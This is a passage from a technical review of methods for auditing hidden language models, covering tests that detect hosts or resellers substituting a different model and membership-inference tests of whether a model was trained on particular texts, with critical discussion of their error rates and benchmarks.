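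Chen first compared 12 pairs of endpoints using 30 texts, and the score perfectly separated same-family pairs from different-family pairs. He then fixed the threshold at 0.725 and tested 12 new pairs, but rate limits, missing counts and account restrictions left only six with enough data. The score correctly classified two of the four same-family pairs, a sensitivity of 50%, and both different-family pairs. With so few pairs, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from 15% to 85%, but the earlier perfect result was clearly misleading. The score missed a pair of Qwen3.8 models and a pair of DeepSeek V4 models, so models with similar names evidently don't always have the same tokenizer and prompt format.

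Token counts are more useful for checking whether a host runs an exact model. Two hosts that run the same model should report the same count for the same message, unless one adds text or uses a different format. Parikh compared token counts to investigate a suspicious endpoint on OpenRouter.

### Audits of companies that host open models

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that hosted Llama models. They compared each endpoint with Meta's published weights at two levels of precision, and flagged it only if it differed from both. Eleven endpoints failed, including all four of Perplexity's. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. All the endpoints from Together AI, Azure and DeepInfra passed. Liang, one of Gao's co-authors, co-founded Together AI. The paper says its authors did not share the work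 with any of the companies before publication.

A failed equality test shows that the replies differ but not why. Parikh's method finds the known model that best explains the replies. In October 2026, he put all 96 questions to 104 OpenRouter endpoints four times each, for $7.20 in total. He could score 96 of the endpoints, which advertised 13 open models between them, and 92 of those matched the model they advertised.

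One of the four exceptions was almost certainly a different model. OpenRouter listed the endpoint as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, but its answers best fitted Google's Gemma 4 31B, and Maverick ranked 91st of the 94 candidates. In two of three replies, the model identified itself as Gemma 4. OpenRouter billed three test messages at 20, 43 and 24 tokens, which exactly matches Gemma 4; Maverick's counts are 15, 40 and 21. The host replied to Parikh that it was serving Meta's official release but did not address the token counts. OpenRouter reproduced the counts, and within a few days it no longer listed the endpoint.

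In another exception, an endpoint advertised as Kimi K2.5 matched that model's predecessor, Kimi K2, probably for a harmless reason. The endpoint answered without reasoning, while other hosts' copies of Kimi K2.5 reasoned every time. When Parikh turned reasoning off at the other hosts, all three that he could score also matched Kimi K2.

The last two cases remain unresolved. Mistral's own endpoint for Mistral Small 3.2 matched a later Mistral release in two of three runs. A DeepSeek V4 Flash endpoint matched a Qwen model once and a Grok model twice, though it had narrowly missed a correct match in the original audit.

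Parikh had built his profiles through OpenRouter's automatic routing, so they could contain answers from the endpoints he was auditing. About 17% of the Mistral Small 3.2 profile came from the mismatched Mistral endpoint. He therefore rebuilt the profiles from other matching hosts of the same models. All four mismatches remained, as did 90 of the 91 matches he could recheck.

The 92 matches don't show that those endpoints were faithful copies. An endpoint serving quantized weights, for example, could still be closer to the advertised model than to any other on the list. A provider who knows the test can also adapt to it, so a match is weaker evidence than a mismatch.

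When Parikh compared each endpoint with other hosts of the same model, 22 of the 96 (23%) differed significantly, and 18 of those still matched the advertised model. Bruckner found large differences in 10 of 34 pairs of hosts (29%), and Gao and colleagues' failure rate was 35%. The three tests aren't equivalent, but together they suggest that hosts often change a model's replies measurably, while outright substitution is rare on OpenRouter. Bruckner describes his ten pairs as differing more than two distinct models typically do, which overstates the result because his cutoff was the level that 95% of pairs of different models exceed.

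### Honest providers that add a prompt

Some differences between hosts come from text they insert before the auditor's message. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) checked token counts at 75 OpenRouter endpoints and found that 44% departed from the model's official prompt format, in some cases because of a hidden system prompt.

They then measured how such prompts affect equality tests by running five small open models with unchanged weights and adding a single space, a one-line instruction to be helpful, or a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. Gao and colleagues' test flagged the model in 10 of the 15 cases (67%), and the rank-based test flagged it in 8 (53%). Even with just the single space, Gao and colleagues' test flagged three of the five models.

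These rejections are correct, because the tests check whether the distribution of replies has changed, and an added prompt does change it. But if an auditor concludes from them that the provider swapped the model, the accusation is false. Only a model swap is fraud, though a customer may also want to know about an added prompt.

Wang and colleagues propose a test that depends less on wording. They give the model a task and several tools that would do it equally well, such as three email services, and count how often it chooses each one. The full test uses 20 tasks with 50 tries each. Models acquire such preferences in training, and a short added prompt seldom changes them. This test wrongly flagged 1 of the 15 cases, or 7%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 32%. All five models also had fewer than two billion parameters. Without an added prompt,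 the tool test and both text-based tests distinguished all 630 pairs of 36 models, so the tool test's advantage is fewer false alarms.

The tool test accepted seven of nine live endpoints, the rank-based test accepted two, and Gao and colleagues' test accepted one. Nobody outside the hosting companies knows which model each endpoint was running, so these results show how much the choice of test matters but not which test was right.

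### Audits of resellers

Some companies resell access to proprietary models at a discount or in countries where the developer doesn't offer it. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 unofficial resellers in the code behind 187 research papers. They used LLMmap to audit the same eight models at three of these resellers. LLMmap sends an endpoint a few carefully designed questions and classifies the replies with a trained model. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 (46%) matched a model other than the one advertised.

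These 11 cases aren't equally convincing. In four, the closest match came from a different developer. For example, an endpoint sold as GPT-4o mini matched Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. In another four, the match was a newer or larger model from the same developer, such as GPT-4o in place of GPT-4o mini. A reseller trying to save money would have little reason to make that change, so LLMmap may have misidentified some of these models. The remaining three were DeepSeek endpoints that matched a different DeepSeek model.

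The most striking result is doubtful. LLMmap matched two endpoints sold as GPT-5 to GLM-4-9B, an open model with nine billion parameters. But their accuracy on AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition, was only 2 to 8 points below that of the official GPT-5, and GLM-4-9B is far too weak to have answered most of those questions. An equality test flagged both endpoints on mathematics and science questions, so they differed from the official service in some way. LLMmap may have picked the nearest entry on its list for a model missing from the list, or the resellers may have sent different requests to different models.

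A correct match doesn't guarantee quality either. All three resellers' Gemini 2.5 Flash endpoints matched the model, but they scored about 37% on medical exam questions, compared with 84% for Google's own service.

Zhang and colleagues tested LLMmap on six endpoints they had set up themselves and found a false positive rate of 3% and a false negative rate of 5%. Those figures may not apply to resellers, which can add their own prompts and change the settings. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods under six such configurations, which used different role prompts and sampling temperatures and sometimes included extra documents.

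| Method | What it compares | Honest endpoints wrongly flagged | Substitutions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| KBF | Answers about obscure facts | 0 of 30 | 60 of 60 |
| IRIS | Requested random digits and bits | 6 of 30 | 48 of 60 |
| LLMmap | Replies to a few designed questions | 19 of 30 | 46 of 60 |
| ZeroPrint | Changes in replies after small edits to the question | 23 of 30 | 45 of 60 |
| Model Equality Testing | Character-by-character distributions | 29 of 30 | 60 of 60 |

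Fang and colleagues developed KBF themselves and had kept only questions that the model answered consistently when the prompt or settings changed, so the comparison favors KBF. It still shows that a high detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, since Model Equality Testing caught every substitution by flagging nearly everything.

KBF uses questions with numerical answers that a model recalls consistently but other models often don't, such as the height of a little-known hill. The model may be wrong, as long as it gives the same wrong answer each time. Fang and colleagues first put the questions to the official service twice to measure how often its answers differ. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, this happened on about 3 of 224 questions (1.3%). To allow for sampling error, the researchers use the upper end of a 99% confidence bound, about 4.4% here, as the normal rate. They flag a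 reseller if its rate of disagreement with the official answers is significantly higher. One reseller's Sonnet endpoint disagreed on 13.4% of questions and was flagged. Another disagreed on 5.4%, which was too close to the normal rate to be flagged.

Fang and colleagues tested 28 endpoints at six resellers. Seven failed, two of them close to the threshold. Six of the seven were Claude endpoints, and none of the six GPT-5.4 endpoints failed. At seven resellers that sold Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices, the cheaper version failed at five and the more expensive one at only one. Some resellers replacing expensive models to save money could explain this, but so could different prompts or settings in the cheaper versions. Once the questions are ready, such an audit costs only about $0.67 even for GPT-6 Astra.

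Detection is harder when a reseller sends only some of the requests to a substitute model. In simulations, KBF needed 15% to 55% of requests to be substituted, depending on the models, to catch the reseller 95% of the time. The tool test stopped detecting GPT-4o mini in place of GPT-4o once half the requests went to the real GPT-4o. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) also tries to distinguish full from partial substitution, but the auditor needs trusted access to each candidate substitute to build its profile.

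### What the auditor can compare against

All these methods need a trusted example of the model the provider claims to serve. For an open-weight model, the auditor can download the weights and run them herself. She can also test explanations for a difference between her copy's outputs and the provider's. For example, if she suspects that the provider has quantized the model, she can quantize her own copy and see whether the difference disappears.

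For a proprietary model, the only reference is the developer's own service, which is enough to check a reseller. Wang and colleagues compared nine OpenAI models on OpenRouter with the same models on OpenAI's API, and all nine matched. This comparison can't check the developer, because if OpenAI replaced one of its models with a quantized copy for every customer, the reference would change too, and honest resellers would still match it.

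Gao and colleagues suggest that their test could also detect changes in the official service if the auditor saved its replies and repeated the questions later. The test could not show whether the developer had changed the weights, the system prompt or the software, or whether the service had been running the advertised model at the start. Token counts don't settle this either. Parikh found that five proprietary models, including GPT-5.5, knew the current date although OpenRouter had billed him only for his own short question, so they had been given the date in a way the bill didn't show.

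A surrogate can't fill this gap, because its probabilities don't show how the real GPT-6 should have answered. The auditor would need the developer to provide something, such as a version it promises not to change, or hardware attestation, in which the server's processor certifies what software it is running.

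## Testing what a hidden model was trained on

A publisher may suspect that a developer trained a model on its books, or an evaluator may worry that the training data included her test questions. Both need to find out whether a model was trained on particular texts, a problem called membership inference. Researchers call a text from the training data a member and any other text a non-member.

### The membership signal

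Training adjusts a model's weights to make the training texts more probable, so those texts tend to get a higher likelihood than similar texts that weren't in the training data. But developers of large models usually train on most of their data only once or a few times, so the increase for any one text is much smaller than the ordinary differences between texts. A standard software licence that was never in the training data might have an average log-likelihood of −0.5 per token, while a strange poem that was in it might have −4.

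The auditor therefore needs the hidden model's log-likelihood for the text and the log-likelihood she should expect if the developer had left the text out. Other models can help her estimate both. A method called PETAL uses a surrogate to help estimate the hidden model's probabilities. LiRA, a stronger method, uses reference models that the auditor trains with and without the text to estimate what log-likelihood to expect.

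### PETAL: a surrogate that converts similarity into probability

*Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents PETAL, a method for auditors who can see only a model's text output. At each position in the text being tested, the auditor submits the preceding text and measures how similar in meaning the hidden model's next token is to the real one. She uses only the first token of each reply because later tokens continue the model's own wording and drift away from the text.

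The surrogate converts these similarities into estimated probabilities. The auditor runs the surrogate over the same text, where she can see both the similarities and the real log probabilities, and fits a straight line to them. Suppose the line is

log p = 3.7 · similarity − 4.2

and the text reads "The ship left at dawn". If the hidden model continues "The ship left at" with "sunrise", which has a similarity of 0.8 to "dawn", the estimated probability of "dawn" is 0.29. If it continues with "once", at a similarity of 0.2, the estimate is 0.03. (The similarities and the 4.2 are invented.) He and colleagues found slopes between 3.47 and 3.83 for four quite different open models, so the choice of surrogate seems to matter little for the slope.

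PETAL was tested on WikiMIA, a benchmark whose members are Wikipedia passages about events before 2017 and whose non-members are passages about events from 2023 onwards. On four open models, PETAL's AUROC was between 0.58 and 0.64, within 0.01 of the AUROC from plain likelihood, which uses the models' real probabilities but is itself a weak test. At a 1% false positive rate, PETAL identified between 1.6% and 4.9% of the members.

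The surrogate may also contribute more to the score than its role suggests. The published algorithm fits a new line for each text, and an ordinary regression line always passes through the averages of its data. A text's PETAL score therefore equals

surrogate's average log probability + slope · (hidden model's average similarity − surrogate's average similarity)

The first term does not depend on the hidden model. If members happen to be more predictable to the surrogate than non-members, PETAL can separate them even when the hidden model supplies no information. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) describes PETAL as learning the mapping first and then applying it to the hidden model. If the auditor fitted one line for all texts, the surrogate would not affect the ranking of those texts, because it would depend only on average similarity.

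On WikiMIA, He and colleagues also subtracted each hidden model's perplexity from GPT-2 XL's to correct for how predictable the text is in general. AUROC fell to between 0.40 and 0.50, which suggests that most of the apparent membership signal was also present in GPT-2 XL's scores.

### LiRA: reference models that show what to expect

LiRA, short for Likelihood Ratio Attack, estimates how the hidden model would have scored the text if it had been trained on it and if it had not. As Jebreel and colleagues (2026) describe in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, the auditor trains many reference models on random subsets of similar data, only some of which include the text. She fits one bell curve to the scores from the models trained on the text and another to the scores from the rest. Then she checks under which curve the hidden model's score is more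 likely.

Suppose the text averages −2.36 per token in models trained on it and −2.40 in the others, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both groups. The hidden model gives it −2.32. That is 0.8 standard deviations above the first average and 1.6 above the second, so the likelihood ratio is

exp((1.6² − 0.8²) / 2) = 2.6

The score is 2.6 times as likely if the text was in the training data as if it was not. A threshold on likelihood alone could not have shown this, because it would treat −2.32 the same for a licence and a poem.

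Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested how far this approach can go. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on random halves of large collections of web text. Because chance alone decided which texts were members, differences in date or topic could not help the attack. With 128 reference models and a single pass through an amount of data suited to each model's size, the AUROCs were:

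| Parameters (millions) | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.592 |
| 85 | 0.699 |
| 140 | 0.683 |
| 302 | 0.689 |
| 489 | 0.547 |
| 604 | 0.654 |
| 1,018 | 0.553 |

More reference models would hardly have helped, since going from 128 to 256 improved the AUROC by only 0.2%. Repeated training helped much more, with ten passes through the same data raising the AUROC for a 140-million-parameter model from 0.573 to 0.797.

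Hayes and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for weaker attacks, including any that an outsider could run on a commercial model. The bound is empirical and comes from models far smaller than GPT-5. When they kept the amount of data fixed, their attacks worked better on larger models. Developers may also repeat favoured sources such as Wikipedia, and a text that appears many times in the training data could be much easier to detect than a score of 0.7 suggests. On ordinary web pages, though, an attack with text-only access is unlikely to score above 0.7.

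LiRA's results for individual texts were also unstable. It had close to a 50% chance of flagging many members, and the result could change with the order of the training data. Jebreel and colleagues found similar instability when they retested LiRA on images and purchase records. The items it flagged at very low false positive rates differed considerably from one training run to the next. Flags also became less reliable when they set the threshold using only reference models, as a real auditor would have to, and when at most one candidate in ten was a member.

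### Text-only tests of commercial models

An outsider can't train 128 copies of GPT-5. Niu and colleagues' method, WPMIA (2026), needs neither reference models nor a surrogate. This is the repeated-sampling method described earlier, and its partial credit for a sampled word is

credit = exp((cosine similarity − 1) / τ)

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical words. When τ is 0.1, the setting for commercial models, a word with a similarity of 0.9 counts as 0.37 of a match, and a word with a similarity of 0.5 counts as less than 0.01.

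These estimates separate members from non-members poorly by themselves. On WikiMIA, with the open model Pythia-6.9B, their AUROC was between 0.55 and 0.62. WPMIA gets most of its accuracy from a second step. The auditor estimates the text's log-likelihood three times: alone, after seven known non-members, and after seven known members. The score is

(log-likelihood after non-members − log-likelihood after members) / log-likelihood alone

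Suppose a text has a log-likelihood of −2.4 alone, −2.7 after the non-members and −2.3 after the members. Its score is −0.4/−2.4, or 0.17. Another text has log-likelihoods of −2.4, −2.5 and −2.4, which give a score of 0.04. WPMIA ranks the first text as more likely to be a member because the non-member prefix reduced its likelihood more. This step raised AUROC on Pythia to about 0.85.

For commercial models, Niu and colleagues used WikiMIA-25, a newer benchmark from *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (Yi and Li, 2026). Yi and Li's method, SimMIA, also samples one word at a time but uses only a non-member prefix. An older method, SaMIA, generates whole continuations and measures how much of their wording overlaps with the real text. The table gives AUROCs from Niu and colleagues' comparison, followed by the share of members caught at a 5% false positive rate.

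| Method | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| PETAL | no result | 0.671 (23.9%) | 0.780 (35.4%) |
| SaMIA | 0.626 (8.0%) | 0.570 (15.0%) | 0.657 (13.3%) |
| SimMIA | 0.605 (6.2%) | 0.741 (28.5%) | 0.833 (37.2%) |
| SimMIA, exact matches only | 0.657 (6.2%) | 0.757 (30.2%) | 0.906 (73.3%) |
| WPMIA | 0.663 (22.1%) | 0.782 (36.5%) | 0.910 (67.3%) |

WPMIA averages 42%, but its results for Claude and GPT-5-Chat differ threefold. If one in ten candidate texts were in the training data, about two-thirds of its flags on Claude would be wrong.

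The test was also small, with 120 members and 120 non-members of about 32 words each, some of which were used in the prefixes. A 5% false positive rate on 120 texts is six false alarms, so the true rate at the same threshold could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. The results may also not be easy to reproduce. Yi and Li reported that SimMIA reached an AUROC of 0.867 on Claude Haiku 4.5 and caught 51.3% of members. When Niu and colleagues reran it, they got 0.605 and 6.2%. SimMIA's accuracy varied with the choice of prefix texts in Yi and Li's repeated runs, but typically by only two to four points.

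WPMIA also depends on its prefixes, which is a problem for an outsider who doesn't know what the training data contained. On Pythia, swapping one member with one non-member in the prefixes cut the share of members caught from 28% to 16%. Swapping three of each reduced AUROC to 0.49. With prefixes that a language model helped write, WPMIA had an AUROC of 0.75 and caught 15% of members.

Sampling every word of the 240 passages also took about 240,000 requests per model, which cost $267 for GPT-5-Chat, $241 for Claude and $78 for Gemini. At GPT-5-Chat's rate of roughly $1.10 per passage, testing a whole 90,000-word book would cost about $3,000. More samples per word would cost more but might improve the results. On Pythia, going from 10 to 100 samples per word raised average AUROC from 0.68 to 0.84 on 32-word texts.

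Quizzes are a cheaper alternative. In *Pop Quiz Attack* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the auditor has GPT-4 write four multiple-choice questions about a text and puts them to the hidden model. If the model answers at least two correctly, the auditor labels the text a member of the training data. The average AUROC was 0.873, but the researchers had first fine-tuned the hidden models on the member texts, so the result is weak evidence about detecting texts in the much larger pretraining data. With four options per question, a model that guessed at random would pass 26% of the quizzes. A model can also answer questions about a book correctly because it was trained on reviews of the book rather than the book itself.

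### Telling members apart without querying the model

WPMIA's AUROC of 0.910 on GPT-5-Chat is well above anything LiRA achieved under typical training. The design of the benchmark probably explains much of the difference. Consider two invented passages:

- "The 2016 regatta took place in Bergen from 3 to 5 June."
- "The 2025 regatta took place in Bergen from 6 to 8 June."

If all the members date from before 2017 and all the non-members from after 2022, an auditor can classify every passage correctly by reading the year, without querying the model. A high score on such a benchmark might show that an attack detects membership, or only that it detects dates.

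Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tested such "blind" methods in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*. On WikiMIA, a rule that looked only at the latest date in each passage caught 52.3% of members at a 5% false positive rate, compared with 43.2% for the best published attack at the time. A simple classifier that counted words caught 94.7%. WPMIA later averaged between 35% and 41% on the same benchmark, depending on passage length, which is still below the date rule.

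Das and colleagues found the same problem in all eight benchmarks they examined, and dates were not the only clue. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) reached similar conclusions in *Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere*, using their own word-counting classifier. On old books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.997, partly because the site had changed its standard text at the start and end of each book. The AUROC was still 0.889 after they removed the first and last tenth of every book. Narrowing the time gap helps but may not remove every clue. For example, when Das and colleagues compared research papers from February and March 2023, the March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4", which OpenAI released that month.

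WikiMIA-25 has the same problem. Its members are passages about events from 2015 and 2016, and its non-members are about events from March to September 2025. Neither Yi and Li nor Niu and colleagues list a blind method among their baselines. Until someone runs one, the WikiMIA-25 results can't show how well any of these methods detects training data.

WPMIA's prefixes may even make the problem worse. After seven passages about 2025, almost any language model will assign a higher probability to another passage about 2025 and a lower one to a passage about 2016. WPMIA's score would therefore tend to separate the two groups even if the developer had trained on neither. The experiments fit this explanation. Accuracy was poor without prefixes and high with them, and when the prefixes were correctly labelled pieces of code, AUROC fell to 0.565. This isn't proof, because code may also be too different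 from Wikipedia to bring out a genuine membership signal.

WikiMIA-25 will also stop working as models are updated. Yi and Li built it because an earlier version ended in March 2024, while the oldest Gemini model still available was trained on data up to June 2024. Any model whose training data extends past September 2025 may have been trained on the benchmark's non-members.

Another benchmark, MIMIR, avoids a date split by drawing members and non-members from the training and test portions of the Pile, a public dataset. It excludes non-members that share too many seven-word sequences with the training data. This makes the two groups more distinct but leaves unusual texts among the non-members. The next table compares the AUROC that Meeus and colleagues got from word counts alone with the AUROC that Yi and Li got from SimMIA on Pythia-6.9B.

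| Source of the texts | Word counts, no model | SimMIA |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 0.860 | 0.837 |
| PubMed | 0.783 | 0.676 |
| arXiv | 0.730 | 0.735 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.799 | 0.913 |
| Wikipedia | 0.580 | 0.648 |
| General web pages | 0.539 | 0.571 |

SimMIA does clearly better than word counts on the mathematics problems and somewhat better on Wikipedia. It may be detecting membership there, or other differences that word counts miss. Meeus and colleagues ran a range of attacks on the same family of models, using a milder version of MIMIR on which word counts beat guessing only for GitHub. None of the attacks did significantly better than chance, although most used the model's real probabilities.

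### Why a false positive rate is so hard to establish

Better benchmarks would show which attacks work on average. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that these benchmarks still wouldn't let an auditor prove that a model was trained on a particular text.

To prove that a hidden model was trained on a particular text, an auditor would have to show that the model's score would be very unusual if the developer had left the text out. The false positive rate is the share of models trained without the text that her test would still flag. To measure it, she would need a sample of such models, which statisticians call a sample from the null hypothesis. She has only one model, and doesn't know whether its training data included the text. Only the developer could retrain it without the text, at enormous cost.

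The usual substitute is to run the test on other texts known to be absent from the training data and count the false alarms. This gives the false alarm rate for those texts, which can differ from the rate for the text in question. Suppose a developer trained many models without a certain poem, and half of them predicted it well anyway, while all of them predicted every other unseen poem badly. A test that flags well-predicted poems would raise no false alarms on a thousand other unseen poems, but it would wrongly flag this one for half of the models.

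This example is extreme, and in practice low error rates on very similar texts would be some evidence. But the auditor has to find those texts, and most candidates differ from the text she is testing. Texts from after the training cutoff differ in date. If she compares texts from just before and just after the cutoff, the test can't cover anything older. The developer may also have collected the source of those texts months earlier, so that even the texts from before the cutoff are non-members.

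An author could compare the hidden model's score for her published book with its scores for earlier drafts that nobody else has read, but a difference wouldn't prove that the model was trained on the book. People write about published books, and the model may have learned from what they wrote. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and might equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model whose developer had removed every excerpt of the books from its training data would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to "Leo Osborne", because the web is full of reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia entries about Harry Potter.

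An open surrogate doesn't show how the hidden model would have behaved if it hadn't been trained on the auditor's text. If the surrogate's training data are public, the auditor can confirm that they exclude her text and see how the surrogate scores it, but she learns only how one other model behaves. LiRA's reference models come closer, but an outsider doesn't know enough about a frontier model's data and training to build them.

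### Randomly chosen texts

An author who plans ahead can get a valid false positive rate by choosing what to publish at random. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding a canary, a random string that carries no information, for example hidden in the code of a web page. The author draws one string from a large set X and publishes only that one. After the developer releases a model, she scores the candidates and checks where the published string ranks. If she makes her claim only when it is among the top k, then

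false positive rate ≤ k / |X|

where |X| is the number of candidates. The proof is short. If the string did not influence the model, the model's ranking of the candidates has nothing to do with which one she drew. At most k candidates can be in the top k, so her string is one of them with a probability of at most k/|X|. With 1,000 candidates and k = 10, the false positive rate is at most 1%.

This argument holds for any scoring method that treats all the candidates alike. The 1% limit would still apply if an auditor used a rough text-only estimate or one from a badly matched surrogate. Poor scores would only make her more likely to miss a canary that was in the training data. Log probabilities for submitted text would make the ranking more sensitive.

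A canary that appears only once in a huge dataset may leave no measurable trace. Publishing the same canary on many pages should help, given how much repetition helped LiRA, but a developer may remove hidden text or duplicates before training. Canaries also can't help test for training on books and articles that are already online.

Watermarked text works on the same principle. The author uses a secret random key to choose a "green" list of words, then uses those words slightly more often than usual. If the developer trains on enough of this writing, the model's output will also contain more green words than expected, and an auditor can use a standard statistical test to calculate how unlikely that would be by chance. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that this works when as little as 5% of the training text is watermarked. One publisher's work would make up far less than 5% of a frontier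 model's pretraining data, so the method looks better suited to detecting fine-tuning on a small dataset.

### Recovering a text word for word

For texts already published, the most convincing evidence is a prompt that makes the model reproduce a long passage exactly. The New York Times used this kind of evidence in its lawsuit against OpenAI. Zhang and colleagues estimate the false positive rate as roughly

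(number of prompts tried) / (number of plausible continuations)

Suppose a passage continues for 50 tokens, with two equally likely choices for each token. There are 2⁵⁰ possible continuations, or about 10¹⁵. Even after a million prompts, the chance of producing the right one by luck would be about one in a billion.

Real continuations are not equally likely, so this is only a guide. It fails for lists, legal boilerplate and anything else with an obvious next line. The prompt must not contain the passage, and the auditor should turn off web search, since a model with access to the original page can copy it. The passage may also have entered the training data through a quotation or a pirated copy. In that case, the test would still show that the developer trained on those words, but not that it took them from the publisher's website or used the whole book.

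Extraction misses most members. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be members, of which 713 were. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each text and calculated its chance of producing the next 50. Even for the member that was easiest to extract, an auditor would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of getting those 50 tokens.

The claims an auditor can defend therefore differ greatly between methods:

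| Evidence | What she can claim | What she can't claim |
|---|---|---|
| A high PETAL, SimMIA or WPMIA score | The text looks more familiar to the model than her comparison texts do, which may justify asking the developer about it | That the developer trained on it, or that her chance of a false accusation is 5% |
| A high LiRA score | The text was probably a member, with error rates measured on models whose training she can repeat | The same error rates for a frontier model |
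| A canary ranked in the top 1% | The training data included the canary or a copy of it, with at most a 1% chance of such a result by luck | That the data included everything else on the page |
| A watermark in the model's output | Some of the training data had the watermark, with a calculated chance of error | Which texts the developer used |
| A long, unpredictable passage reproduced exactly | The training data included that passage from some source | That they included the whole work, or which copy the developer used |

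None of these tests can show that a text was absent from the training data, so a developer can't use a negative result to clear itself. At a 5% false positive rate, WPMIA missed 78% of the presumed members on Claude Haiku 4.5. A canary that ranks no better than chance may still have been in the training data but affected the model too little to detect.

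## What partial access from the provider would add

Providers already hold much of what outside auditors lack: the model's real probabilities, the hidden prompt, a record of which version was running and, often, a copy of each reply. They could share some of this without releasing the weights. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) write that any such decision has to balance trade secrets, security and privacy, and the auditor's limited resources. They propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor first decides what claim to test and what error rates she can accept, then works out what evidence she needs.

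### Log probabilities for the model's own replies

An endpoint that returns the most likely tokens with their log probabilities lets the auditor skip most of her sampling. In the earlier "petrichor" example, 60 replies left a standard error of about 6 percentage points, and reducing it to 1 point would take about 1,900 replies. If the word is a single token, one call with log probabilities returns its probability. The reduction in sampling is even larger for rare answers, because estimating a probability of 0.001 to within a tenth of its value takes about 100,000 samples.

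Partial access would make it much easier to check a company that hosts an open-weight model. The auditor could send forty questions to the endpoint and to her own copy of the model, then compare the numbers. Small differences would still be ambiguous, since identical weights can behave differently on a busy server. Parikh cites a test in which Qwen3 235B gave 80 distinct completions in 1,000 runs at temperature zero, a setting that should always pick the most likely token.

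In late 2026, the three largest labs offer little of this access. OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference page for its main interface, lists log probabilities as an option, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't support them.

Permitted requests can fail too. In spring 2026, developers in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* tested several models with reasoning switched off. GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives per token, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned a server error when developers requested more than one. GPT-5.4 later returned 20, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed. In another thread, *Missing logprobs in Chat Completions response*, a respondent, apparently OpenAI staff, said the logprobs field is optional by design and can be empty even when requested.

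Gemini 3 models no longer return log probabilities, but the developer J_Kvt still received them from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. Another developer reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that they had stopped working on two preview models that day. Google's forum reply covers only the 3.X models, so it doesn't establish whether Gemini 4 returns them.

Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible interface never returns log probabilities and allows only one reply per request. Claude 4.7 and later models also reject any temperature below 1. An auditor using this interface therefore has to count ordinary samples to estimate probabilities, collecting them one request at a time.

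### Scoring a text the auditor supplies

An auditor could use OpenAI's older completions interface to get the model's log probability for every token in an existing text, such as an essay, by submitting it as the prompt. OpenAI's *Create completion* describes the two options needed. One, called "echo", returns the prompt along with the completion, and the other returns log probabilities with up to five alternatives per token.

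*Glimpse* depended on this interface, and its experiments show how much scoring access can improve detection. On ChatGPT texts in six languages other than English, Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.977 with GPT-3.5's probabilities, compared with 0.886 with the usual pair of open models. The provider wouldn't need to reveal many alternative tokens, since some versions of the method did best with only the most likely token at each position. Scoring also cost about a tenth as much as an older method that asks the model for ten new completions per text.

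Such a method depends on access that the provider can withdraw, as OpenAI later did. After OpenAI withdrew GPT-4's top probabilities, Wong and colleagues had to run *Glimpse* on davinci-002, an older base model. OpenAI then announced in *Deprecations* that it would shut down davinci-002 and the two other models on the completions interface on 28 September 2026. The interface's reference page still listed all three in November, but if OpenAI kept to its schedule, it no longer offers any model that can score a submitted text this way.

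The GPT-4 version that *Glimpse* used should also be gone. *Deprecations* gives its shutdown date as 26 March 2026, while OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* gives 23 October. Nobody can now repeat the published GPT-4 experiments through OpenAI's public API.

Membership inference would also take fewer requests with a scoring endpoint. Niu and colleagues needed about 240,000 requests per model to estimate the probabilities of 240 short passages. With the endpoint, they could have submitted each passage three times, once alone and once after each of the two prefixes, or 720 requests in total. The scores would be exact, but the auditor still couldn't compare them with scores from a version of the model trained without the text.

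### Why exact scores would not identify the author

Suppose a provider let an auditor score a suspicious essay with the exact model she suspects. The score would still depend on the prompt, which she doesn't have. To calculate how likely the model was to write the essay, she would need

P(text | model) = Σ P(prompt) · P(text | prompt, model)

summed over every prompt that someone might have used. If the right prompt raised the probability of "ship" in the earlier example from 0.01 to 0.5, that one word would make the text fifty times as likely. Reasoning models add another unknown, because the visible reply also depends on hidden reasoning that the auditor can't see.

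Related models would be hard to tell apart even if she knew the prompt. If two versions of a model differ by 0.01 nats per token, as in the earlier example, 200 tokens provide an average of 2 nats of evidence for the right version, or odds of about 7 to 1. For models this similar, the evidence also varies between texts with a standard deviation of about 2 nats, so the wrong version would score higher about 16% of the time, even with exact scoring. Reducing that error rate to 1% would take roughly 1,100 tokens of unedited text.

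Guessing the prompt adds further error. Scoring both versions with the same guess cancels part of it, but two models can respond differently to the same prompt, and the remaining error may easily exceed 2 nats.

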